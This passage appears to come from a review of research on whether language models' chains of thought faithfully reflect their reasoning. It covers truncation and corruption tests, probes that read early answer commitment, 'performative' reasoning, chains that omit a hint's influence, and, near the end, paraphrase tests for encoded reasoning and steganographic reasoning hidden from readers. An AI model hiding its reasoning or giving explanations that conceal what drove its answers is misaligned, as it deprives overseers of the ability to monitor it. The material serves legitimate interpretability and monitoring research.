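A model can rely on its written reasoning without benefiting from it. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many correct answers wrong as it corrected. On HellaSwag, it lowered accuracy.

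Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. To save computation, they compared only the answers given with no reasoning and with full reasoning. On seven of the eight benchmarks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On six of them, the 13-billion model did so more often than any other size, including smaller models, which gained little or nothing from a chain of thought. In sums with 2 to 16 numbers, answers with and without reasoning matched more often when the model was larger or the sum was easier.

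The paper's title uses the word "faithfulness", but the test is closer to a measure of whether the model's answer depends on the written reasoning. This dependence varies with how hard the task is for a particular model. As models get better at answering immediately, they will rely less on the text for the same benchmark, even if they rely on it as much as ever for the hardest problems they can solve.

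### Measuring confidence instead of answers

A model can become much less sure of its answer without changing it. To capture this, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the margin between the logit of the correct answer and that of the strongest wrong one. They divided the margin by the typical spread of the model's logits, so that they could compare models. They then corrupted one step, deleted all later steps, and calculated the loss:

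NLDD = (margin with intact chain − margin after corruption) / |margin with intact chain| × 100

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A score near zero means the change made no difference, and a negative score means it made the model more confident in the correct answer.

The tests ran three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems per task. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, the step where corruption did the most damage.

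| Task | Steps | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 8 | 97 (step 6) | 96 (step 5) | 61 (step 6) |
| Logical deduction | 16 | 21 (step 16) | 84 (step 16) | −52 (step 11) |

On a third task, matching brackets, all three models scored below 13. Gemma never got that task right with a full chain, so its score there means little.

Ye and colleagues call the most damaging step the "reasoning horizon". They place it 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and suggest that developers could in theory drop the steps after it. But the steps they report vary more widely, from step 5 of 8 (63%) to step 16 of 16, which has no later steps to drop.

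The design also makes the scores ambiguous, because each corruption removes every later step. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score for step 7 could mean that the model hardly uses step 7, or that steps 1 to 6 already contained enough. The same problem affects their most striking result, which is that Gemma solved 99% of the deductions with an intact chain and became more confident when they corrupted the chain. They conclude that the written reasoning interfered with an answer Gemma had already computed, but the added confidence could come from the shorter text rather than the error.

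### Reliance in languages a model knows less well

If a model relies on its written reasoning only when it can't recall the answer, it should rely on it more in languages with little training data. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, tested this with 1,347 exam questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. The web corpus they used for comparison has more than 60 million times as much English text as Yoruba. Half the subjects, such as medicine and world religions, mainly require knowledge. The other half are mathematics and logic, where the researchers expected no trend because the model has to work out the answer in any language.

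They gave the questions to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and altered the chains in four ways: keeping only the first third, replacing every character with a dot, swapping one word for its antonym, or rewording the first three quarters and letting the model write the rest. After each change, they measured how far the log-probability of the model's original answer fell.

On knowledge questions, swapping one word noticeably lowered the probability of 4% of the answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. When the swap had an effect, it was no larger in Yoruba than in English. Among questions that a model had answered in both languages, the swap changed only the Yoruba answer in 80 cases and only the English answer in 9. For mathematics and logic questions, these counts were 73 and 40.

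On mathematics and logic, none of the four changes showed significantly more reliance on the written reasoning in languages with less text. When Resck and colleagues kept only the first third of the chain, reliance in these subjects tended to be lower in those languages, and there was no significant trend for knowledge questions.

The models relied much more on their chain of thought in languages where they were less confident (a correlation of −0.97). Within a language, however, less confident answers relied on the chain no more than others did (−0.01). If models turn to the chain when they fail to recall a fact, the pattern should also appear between questions in the same language. The measure of confidence may be at fault. It comes from the model's answer after it has read its own chain, when the median probability is close to 100%, so it is a poor measure of what the model could have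 recalled without the chain.

The trend also depends mainly on Swahili and Yoruba, where the data are weakest. The models produced a usable chain and answer for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones. In Bengali and Swahili, only about half the supposed one-word edits changed exactly one word. The difference between knowledge and reasoning subjects went in the same direction in every check, but it was no longer significant when Resck and colleagues used only clean edits or left out the two models with the least data.

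None of these experiments used a reasoning model trained to write long chains. Resck and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Zhao and colleagues truncated and corrupted longer thinking texts on mathematics problems in 11 languages. Models relied on the texts more in other languages than in English, even though the problems required reasoning. Models may therefore rely on short explanations and long chains differently.

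### Repairs and spare copies

A model that can continue after an error may detect it. Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) studied this in *Schrödinger’s CoT*. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and sums of two three-digit numbers. They put the model's reasoning into a standard form, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". Then they changed a digit at one of 12 places in 256 such chains and let the model continue.

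| What the model did after the error | 60 chains, labelled by people | All 3,072 chains, labelled by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Followed the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that led back to the right sum | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Reached a wrong sum but gave the right answer | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one chain of the third type, the error changed 252 + 100 to 252 + 500. The model continued with "− 325", which brings the total to the correct 427. A calculation that depended on the written steps would not have subtracted 325, so the model must have gotten the right sum from somewhere else.

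The final answer was right in 97% of the chains labelled by people and 88% of those labelled by the language model. The mistake test of Lanham and colleagues would count all of these correct answers as evidence that the model doesn't rely on its text. But in most of these cases, the model had used the text to find a wrong digit. Kang and colleagues object to using the final answer as a measure, because both correcting an error and following it can be signs of real reasoning. They add that a correction is also hard to interpret, because the model may have checked the step or may have detected that the step didn't fit an answer it already had.

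An answer can also survive because the text contains the same information twice. In the chain above, 511 appears as the result of one step and again at the start of the next. Kang and colleagues changed one or both copies and looked at the number the model wrote in place of 541:

- When they changed only the first copy, the next result followed the change in 9.4% of the chains.
- When they changed only the second, it followed in 21.1%.
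- When they changed both, it followed in every chain.

The same thing happened with the final sum, which the chain states twice. Changing only the second statement never affected the answer, but changing both consistently led the model to give the altered sum 99.2% of the time. An experimenter who changed one number at a time would have wrongly concluded that the model mostly ignored its text.

This also weakens one of the paper's conclusions. When Kang and colleagues changed the result of the last addition, the model still gave the original sum about half the time. They infer that the model had already determined the answer independently of the chain. But the numbers 541 and 5 were still unchanged right before the altered result, so the model could have added them again.

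### When the intervention changes the mechanism

Kang and colleagues suspected that the model reads a chain differently once it contains an error. To test this, they recorded the attention patterns from 20 sums without errors and imposed them on runs where they had changed the second copy of 511. This forced the model to gather information from the same positions as in an ordinary run.

With these imposed patterns, the next result followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the network computed its own attention. Imposing patterns from other runs with errors gave 14.7%, so fixing the attention alone doesn't explain the increase. The error seems to make the network shift its attention away from the altered number.

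In a related experiment, researchers left the text unchanged and patched activations from an altered run into one layer at a time. The model mostly followed the altered number when they patched between layers 5 and 19, and mostly kept the original result when they patched earlier or later. This is consistent with early layers detecting the inconsistency, and with patches in the middle layers arriving too late for the network to adjust.

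The model may therefore rely on a written number in ordinary runs but not when an experimenter has altered it. If so, experiments that insert mistakes would underestimate how much the model normally relies on the text. How often this happens elsewhere is an open question. Three-digit addition is easy enough for the model to have another way of getting the answer, and it would have less to fall back on with a problem it couldn't solve without writing out its reasoning.

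### When the answer does change

A changed answer may only mean that the model handled the damaged text badly. When Lanham and colleagues replaced whole chains with long rows of dots, accuracy on two benchmarks fell slightly below what the model achieved with no chain, perhaps because it had rarely seen such sequences in training. Resck and colleagues found that rewording a chain changed the answer about twice as often as swapping a word for its antonym. Their rewording altered the chains so much that they counted it as a form of corruption, although rewording should preserve the meaning.

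Chance also affects the mistake test, because the model writes a new continuation after the error, and even a new continuation of the original, correct sentence would sometimes lead to a different answer. This may be one reason the AOC is higher for mistakes than for early answering on all eight benchmarks. A control would compare continuations after the mistake with new continuations after the original sentence, which is close to the resampling method of Bogdan and colleagues.

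A specific, predicted change in the answer is better evidence, as with the cache transplants in DeepSeek V3. An example is the answer changing from 541 to 641 when both copies of 511 are changed to 611. Multiple-choice questions rarely allow this check, because the answer that follows from the error may not be among the options.

### Reasoning after the end-of-thinking marker

Reasoning models usually mark the end of their thinking with a special token, and the answer follows. To cut the chain short, an experimenter can insert this token early, or right at the start for a no-CoT run. However, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that the model may then carry on reasoning in the part meant for the answer.

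Four open reasoning models answered mathematics and science questions. Two methods for saving computation stopped the reasoning when the model's provisional answers looked confident or consistent. The clearest sign that a model had continued reasoning after being stopped was that it wrote more text and then a second end marker.

| Model | Second marker after an early stop (two methods) | Second marker in no-CoT runs | Tokens after the first marker, no-CoT / full reasoning | Accuracy, no-CoT / full reasoning |
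|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2%, 2.5% | 3.4% | 2,138 / 769 | 33.1% / 51.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3%, 2.8% | 0% | 2,903 / 822 | 67.2% / 83.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3%, 28.4% | 0% | 1,004 / 547 | 57.7% / 76.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9%, 22.8% | 60.3% | 4,794 / 636 | 79.7% / 83.1% |

On one mathematics benchmark, R1-Distill-14B never produced a second marker when it ended its reasoning by itself. Second markers became more common as the experimenters cut more of the chain, reaching about 40% when they removed over nine tenths of it. The text before the second marker looked like ordinary reasoning. On the hardest mathematics problems, with one of the stopping methods, this text had a median length of 4,674 tokens and included 22 uses of "Wait", a typical sign that a model is rechecking its work.

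When QwQ-32B was supposed to answer without a chain of thought, it still wrote an average of 4,794 tokens, or 87% of the length of its full runs, including their answers. Its accuracy was 79.7% in these runs and 83.1% with a chain of thought, but the small gap is misleading as evidence that the chain hardly matters. The other models also wrote much longer answers when they had to skip the thinking section. A second marker is not a reliable test for remaining reasoning, since Qwen3-14B wrote 2,903 tokens without producing one.

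Models seem to write a second marker partly because later tokens attend too little to the inserted one. When Koh and colleagues made later tokens attend more to it, the share of R1-Distill-14B's runs with a second marker fell from 16.3% to 3.8% under one stopping method. Among 99 affected answers on one mathematics benchmark, accuracy dropped from 91.9% to 79.8%, so the extra reasoning had probably helped. The same change had less effect on QwQ-32B, which may have learned in training to write a second marker.

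The problem doesn't arise if the next token has to be the answer, as in the early-answering test of Lanham and colleagues. If the model can write freely, experimenters need to count the tokens after the marker and check them for reasoning. Adding a phrase just before the marker to announce the answer reduced the rate in R1-Distill-14B to 0.1%, though its replies still averaged 444 tokens.

### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

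Another common test alters the question instead of the reasoning by adding a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A but its chain of thought never mentions the professor, the chain counts as unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran this test on three small models with three types of hint, and at least 80% of the chains counted as unfaithful.

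They argue that this confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. A short text can't list everything that influenced a large network, and what it does include may still have affected the answer. To check, they took the chains that had failed the test and replaced them with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers. With Qwen3-32B in thinking mode and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the figure reached 72% when the hint marked the suggested option with black squares.

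They also separated two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(question, chain) be the probability of the hinted answer:

- Direct effect: p(with hint, original chain) − p(without hint, original chain)
- Effect through the text: p(without hint, new chain) − p(without hint, original chain)

The new chain is the one the model writes when it sees the hint. Suppose the probability is 10% at first, 30% when the experimenter adds the hint but keeps the original chain, and 40% when they remove the hint but keep the new chain. The hint's direct effect is then 20 percentage points, and its effect through the text is 30.

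With the professor hint, the effect through the text was clearly above zero for all three small models on every benchmark, although the chains didn't mention the hint. A model might, for example, have written only arguments for the professor's answer and then followed them. But when the hint was hidden in the question's metadata, the new chain made Qwen3-32B less likely to give the hinted answer.

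These results show that a model's answer can depend on a chain that leaves out an important influence. Zaman and Srivastava call such a chain faithful, which is reasonable if a partial account counts as faithful. But someone who reads the chain to learn why the model chose A won't learn about the professor's influence.

Zaman and Srivastava have weaker evidence that the chains are merely incomplete. They generated many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a group would mention the hint. For one small model and the professor hint, this chance rose to almost 90% with 16 chains. But if each chain had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 independent chains would mention it 81% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the chance barely rose with more chains for the other two hints in the small models, whereas random mentions should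 make it rise for every hint. But it would also barely rise if the models almost never mentioned those two hints.

The language model used to detect whether a chain mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of all real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the three-dots test on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

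## When does a reasoning model settle on its answer?

The early-answering test of Lanham and colleagues makes a model answer after each sentence of its chain of thought, so it also shows how the model's answer develops. Sometimes the answer stays the same throughout. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing as if it were still working on a question, although its activations already point strongly to one answer.

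The experiments tested two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, on four-option multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps to answer.

### Three ways to read an unfinished chain

The researchers cut each chain at many points and predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

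- **Attention probe:** a small classifier takes one layer's activations at every token so far and gives a probability for each option.
- **Forced answer:** the model has to answer at once, as in early answering, and the researchers compare its logits for the four letters.
- **Text monitor:** another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the option it seems to favour. Its instructions tell it not to solve the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text gives no clear sign.

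A prediction counts as correct if it matches the answer the model eventually gives, even if that answer is wrong.

On MMLU-Redux, a linear probe that read one token at a time was right only 32% of the time for R1, where chance was about 28%, while the attention probe was right 88% of the time. Most tokens in a long chain have little to do with the answer, so a probe that reads only one usually fails. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token and takes a weighted average of the activations, much as an attention head does. A few informative tokens can then determine the result, wherever they are. Boppana and colleagues trained it on chains cut at random points so that it would work at any stage.

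They also trained an identical probe on random labels, and it did no better than guessing. They take this as evidence that the real probe reads out an answer rather than computes it. But a probe trained on random labels would fail in either case, so this control can't distinguish between the two.

### How far the text lags behind

To measure the gap between activations and text, the researchers plotted each method's accuracy against the position in the chain, smoothed the curves, and compared their slopes in steps of 5%:

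performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% over the chain, while the monitor's rises steadily from 20% to 100%. If the chain's length is counted as 1, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, and the rate is their difference, 0.6. If both rise from 30% to 100%, the rate is zero. The same calculation works with forced answers in place of the probe.

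| Model | Benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the probe's rate is about 35 times as high on the recall questions as on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it is less than twice as high, so the split between performative and genuine reasoning is much less clear.

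The rate also doesn't capture a constant gap between the probe and the monitor. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead throughout, the slopes would be equal and the rate would be zero. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe was weaker because the researchers had trained it only on MMLU questions. It averaged 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, so it may have missed some early answers. But forced answers, which need no training, show the same pattern.

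On one MMLU question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

In another question, R1 had to work out what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe at first predicted the option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 identified the specified version as Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. So a confident prediction partway through doesn't mean that the remaining text has no effect on the answer.

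### Model size and second thoughts

The answer tended to be readable earlier in larger models. Averaged over the whole chain, the best probe got 55% right for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion, 73% for 32 billion and 88% for the full R1. In the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and rose mostly in the second half of the chain. This agrees with Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models often depend less on written reasoning for the same questions. The models differ in more than size, though, since the four smaller ones are Qwen models trained on R1's outputs. Most of the probes for the 14-billion model also failed, perhaps because of problems in training the probes.

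Boppana and colleagues looked at moments when a model backtracks, has a sudden insight or reconsiders. In 215 of 522 R1 chains on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These chains had 2.0 such moments per hundred steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6. These roughly twofold differences are much weaker than the abstract's claim that such moments appear "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief.

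The timing was also inconsistent. In R1's chains on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction. This wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond, and the results varied considerably with the window length and the size of the shift. Expressions of doubt are therefore somewhat more common when the activations indicate uncertainty, but a single "wait" is weak evidence that the model is changing its answer.

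### The commitment boundary

If a model could have answered correctly without any reasoning, being able to read its answer early is unsurprising. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) excluded those cases by keeping only chains where the immediate answer was wrong and the full text raised the model's confidence by at least 50 percentage points. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and GPQA-Diamond.

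After each sentence, they forced an answer and recorded the probability of its first token, p(i). The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

i* = the sentence i for which p(i) − p(i−1) is largest

If the probability starts at 10% and becomes 12%, 15%, 85% and 88% after the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence, where it rises by 70 percentage points.

Any chain has a largest rise, so finding one doesn't show that the model committed to an answer at that point. How sharply confidence rose and how long it stayed high are better evidence. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In every chain tested, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its levels with no text and with the full text.

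The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma, depending on the task, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than task difficulty. This seems to conflict with the results for R1, but Scalena and colleagues had already removed the questions that a model could answer immediately, which removed much of the contrast between easy and hard questions.

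An early boundary means something different here than an early answer does on MMLU-Redux. When a probe can read R1's answer before R1 writes its first word, the written reasoning can't have produced that answer. Gemma answered these questions wrongly when it wrote no reasoning, and something in the first fifth of the chain changed that. An answer that becomes readable partway through may result from the text written so far, and the probe may even pick it up from a sentence that states it.

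The text before the boundary does seem to reflect real reasoning. Models often reached a different answer before their final one, with an average confidence of 69% in gpt-oss-20b. On MATH-500, chains with these temporary answers were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens compared with 306). When gpt-oss-20b attempted the same problem several times, it tended to reach the same temporary answers.

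The researchers also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains of thought on AIME 2025, each by up to 5. The table shows how often the final answer stayed the same.

| Numbers altered | Before or at the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two conditions aren't quite comparable. When the experimenters altered the earlier text, they deleted everything after the boundary, so the model couldn't recover the right numbers from later text, but they left the earlier text intact when they altered the later text. The earlier text clearly matters more, but 28% of the answers still changed when the experimenters altered half the later numbers. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, which is too strong for this result because it means that the text accompanies the answer without influencing it.

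### Finding the boundary from activations

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to detect when the model settles on its answer as it writes. The probes classify each sentence as having no answer yet, a temporary answer, or the final answer. The researchers trained them only on MATH-500.

On the other three benchmarks, the probes detected the boundary in 69% to 99% of chains, depending on the model and task. They fired too early in up to 21% of chains, and at the exact sentence in no more than 25%. Detections were supposed to come at the boundary or shortly after it, but the median delays reported for Gemma were long, at 25% to 36%. Gemma's probe also detected only 62% of boundaries on MATH-500 itself, compared with at least 98% on the new tasks. The probes have clearly learned something that transfers, but they are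 better at recognising that a model has settled than at finding when it did.

### A belief or a forecast?

Boppana and colleagues describe their probe as reading the model's belief, but they trained it to predict which letter the model would eventually write. It could succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with that letter.

When the next word a model will write is the name of an option, its activations have to represent that option, even if the model goes on to reject it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained two probes of the same design at the position just before a model first named a wrong candidate, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

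For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 97% of the time and the second 22%, barely above guessing. The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. So a high score for a probe like this may only mean that the model is about to write the answer.

Han and colleagues got a different result in a setting closer to that of Boppana and colleagues. They used an attention probe over the whole chain so far to read Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, at positions where the next option mentioned wasn't the final answer. The probe scored 63 points above the baseline for the final answer, compared with 23 for the next option. Its score for the final answer was 40 points above the baseline even before the text had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave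 the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%, so it can't simply have been solving the questions itself.

This supports the view that a model's eventual answer can be present early. Han and colleagues can't say why the two settings differ, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed together. They tried a matched comparison, but it failed because some of the probes didn't train properly. They didn't find an early answer in a 7-billion-parameter version of R1. A quarter of the way through the model's thinking, their probe was right 29% of the time, versus 27% for always picking the most common letter. But that probe read only the last 64 tokens, so it may have missed the ones that carried the answer.

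Readouts can also detect an answer later than the model settles on it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a derivation in which a logit lens showed commitment only when the model wrote that the minimum value was 16, not during the step that contained the inference. The lens may have detected the token for the answer rather than the knowledge needed to find it.

Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than reading them that the model uses the information a probe finds there. Steering does this by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that steering along the direction a probe found before the chain of thought made models change their final answers. The text that followed sometimes contained invented premises, or conclusions that didn't follow from what the model had written.

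Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a similar result for a model's decision whether to call an external tool. In some cases a probe could read the decision before the model generated its first reasoning token. Steering reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought often justified the new decision.

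These directions therefore influence the outcome as well as predict it, at least in some models. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* interprets the direction as a set of task-relevant concepts that together are enough to determine the answer, so it could influence the outcome without storing the answer itself.

### Does multiple choice inflate the effect?

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at the start will match its final answer about a quarter of the time. The options may also let it recognise an answer it couldn't have produced without them. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning on four kinds of task. They tested four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort.

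| Task | Questions where the answer never changed | Reasoning tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 35–47% |
| Numeric answer | 8–31% | 25–51% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 16–65% |
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 24–53% |

How often a model changes its answer seems to depend heavily on the question format. On numeric questions, Qwen3-4B's answer changed at least once in 81% of cases. Datta and colleagues emphasise the overall average of only 32%, but that figure includes tool choices, which almost never changed, and excludes changes that the model soon reversed.

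The numeric questions were also different questions, taken from a mathematics benchmark, so the gap can't be attributed to the format alone. A cleaner test would give the same questions with and without the options. GPQA-Diamond also has four options, and R1's performativity rate there was close to zero, so multiple choice doesn't produce the effect by itself. The effect also persists without options, since a quarter to a half of the tokens on numeric questions came after the last change.

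### Stopping early

If a model has settled on its answer, stopping it early should not reduce accuracy. Boppana and colleagues ended R1's reasoning when the probe's confidence passed a threshold, and used the probe's prediction as the answer. According to their abstract, this reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Their detailed results are for different thresholds, at which early stopping kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% and 50% fewer tokens, respectively.

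Stopping early with the probes from Scalena and colleagues saved 26% of gpt-oss-20b's tokens on MATH-500 while keeping 98% of its accuracy, or 39% of the tokens while keeping 89% of the accuracy. Results on new tasks were mixed. On logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

Some of the text deleted to achieve these savings may have been useful when the model wrote it. Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its answer last changed, but identifying the last change requires the whole chain. The answer also stays the same whether the model checks it and finds no mistake or repeats itself pointlessly, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the later text was useless.

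In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of shortening the reasoning of Qwen3 models. In their own method, the model checks its reasoning when it writes a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". It receives the question and its reasoning so far in a separate prompt, rates how sufficient the reasoning is from 0 to 100, and stops only at 100. Another method blocks words such as "wait" and "hmm" throughout, and a third skips the thinking section. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and science benchmarks.

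| Model | Full reasoning | Stopped when sufficient | Reflection words blocked | Thinking skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 81.0% | 79.1% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4% | 84.8% | 83.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7% | 84.6% | 83.3% | 71.6% |

Stopping when the reasoning was sufficient removed 29% to 35% of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. Blocking the reflection words removed only 20% to 26% and lowered accuracy by one to three points. This suggests that some of the rechecking corrects mistakes, but the block applied to the whole chain, so it may also have disrupted other reasoning.

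Xiang and colleagues also tried stopping the reasoning as soon as the model was confident in a trial answer. On MATH-500, this was less accurate than two variants that stopped only if the model wrote the end-of-thinking marker after the trial answer, because the models were often confident in wrong answers. A model can be confident in a trial answer that it would have corrected if it had continued.

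Scalena and colleagues warn that later text may have uses that a forced answer doesn't measure, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing for follow-up questions. They also didn't test long tool-use tasks, which may have no single answer for the model to settle on.

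## Does the wording of the reasoning carry more than its meaning?

If a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, it may depend on what the text means to a reader. It may also depend on details that mean nothing to a reader, such as punctuation or the choice between two synonyms. In that case, the text might look like sensible reasoning, but reading it wouldn't reveal the steps the model was using.

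The paraphrase test is designed to tell these cases apart. An experimenter has another language model reword the reasoning, then has the original model answer using the reworded version. Accuracy should stay about the same if the answer depends on the meaning, but fall if it depends on the exact wording, because the paraphrase should scramble whatever information the wording carried.

### Rewording ordinary reasoning

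Lanham and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on the same chat model and eight benchmarks as their truncation test. They had two reasons to suspect that a model might encode information in its phrasing. Training on human ratings rewards correct answers but may also favour short ones, and it could lead a model to disguise reasoning that would be rated badly.

The paraphraser reworded the first sentence of a chain, then the first two, and so on. It was not given the question, so nothing prompted it to improve the argument for the right answer. After each rewording, the original model wrote the rest of the chain and answered. Lanham and colleagues didn't reword whole chains, because the last sentences almost always state the answer and a paraphrase would preserve it.

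The researchers then plotted accuracy against the amount of text before the cut, for both the original and the reworded chains. The two curves were nearly the same on almost all the benchmarks, whether the paraphraser had reworded a little of the chain or most of it. They concluded that the phrasing was unlikely to encode whatever made the reasoning useful.

The result is weaker than eight benchmarks would suggest. The test measures whether rewording removes the benefit of written reasoning, but written reasoning had helped little or not at all except on the algebra problems. The model also continued the chain in its own words, so it could have restored something that the rewording had removed.

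### A repetition on a reasoning model

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open reasoning model, on three kinds of puzzle: calculating dates, finding the largest island in a grid, and making a string of zeros and ones alternate. Another small model solved at most 18% of each kind without reasoning and more than 90% with it, so accuracy had room to fall sharply if the reasoning stopped helping.

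They measured the probability p of the model's original answer before and after rewording the whole chain:

score = [log p(reworded) − log p(original)] / −[log p(reworded) + log p(original)]

A score of zero means the rewording made no difference, and the score approaches −1 as the answer becomes very unlikely. If the probability falls from 50% to 25%, the score is −0.33. But the formula is very sensitive when the model is nearly certain. A fall from 99% to 97% gives −0.50, even though the model would still almost always give the same answer. A negative score therefore shows that the wording had some effect, but not that the answer depended on it.

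Liu and colleagues compared a version of the model trained on ordinary chains with one trained to write its reasoning in substitute words. The ordinary version scored close to zero, as expected if it relied on the meaning. The version with substitute words scored below zero, and a second paraphraser gave similar results. So the test can detect a code, at least one that the experimenters put there.

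The signal was clearest early in training and then faded, most noticeably on the grid puzzles. Liu and colleagues suspect this is partly because the model struggled to stay accurate while writing in a hidden code. A developer who tested only the finished model might therefore miss the signal. There is also no independent way to confirm that the ordinary version was free of hidden codes.

The test covered three kinds of puzzle and one model with 7 billion parameters. Outsiders can't easily repeat it on leading commercial models, because developers often withhold the chain of thought.

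### What can survive a paraphrase

A good paraphrase keeps the ideas and usually their order, so any information a model encoded in that order, or in its choice among equally good examples, could survive rewording. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) adds that a model trained with a paraphraser might learn encodings that survive paraphrasing. Passing the paraphrase test is therefore better evidence if the model has never trained with a paraphraser.

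A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is ambiguous too, because a paraphraser can damage the meaning, as happened in the tests by Resck and colleagues. To attribute the drop to the wording, an experimenter has to check that the paraphrase still contains the same steps.

### Ciphers, hidden messages and hidden calculations

Several different abilities go by the name of hidden reasoning. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, separate three:

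- A model can reason in text that people can't readily follow but that doesn't pretend to be anything else, such as a cipher. A reader would notice at once that something was wrong.
- It can hide a message in ordinary-looking text. The model already has the information and only has to conceal it.
- It can carry out a calculation inside text that seems to be about something else. It then has to hide each intermediate result and use it to work out the next, while keeping the visible text plausible. This is steganographic reasoning.

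Hiding a date in a letter about gardening is far easier than doing long division in that letter with only the hidden digits as scratch paper. Ciphers and steganographic reasoning are both encoded reasoning, since the model can use steps that a reader can't understand, though Schulz and colleagues use "encoded reasoning" only when the encoding isn't concealed.

Correct results in hidden text don't prove that a model reasons through that text, because it may have worked them out silently and then written them down. Schulz and colleagues therefore compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy on the same problems when it answered without a chain of thought. One of their tasks was a shell game in which the model follows a ball as five cups change places. Like Tirosh and colleagues' task with five objects, it probably can't be done in a single forward pass once the sequence is long enough.

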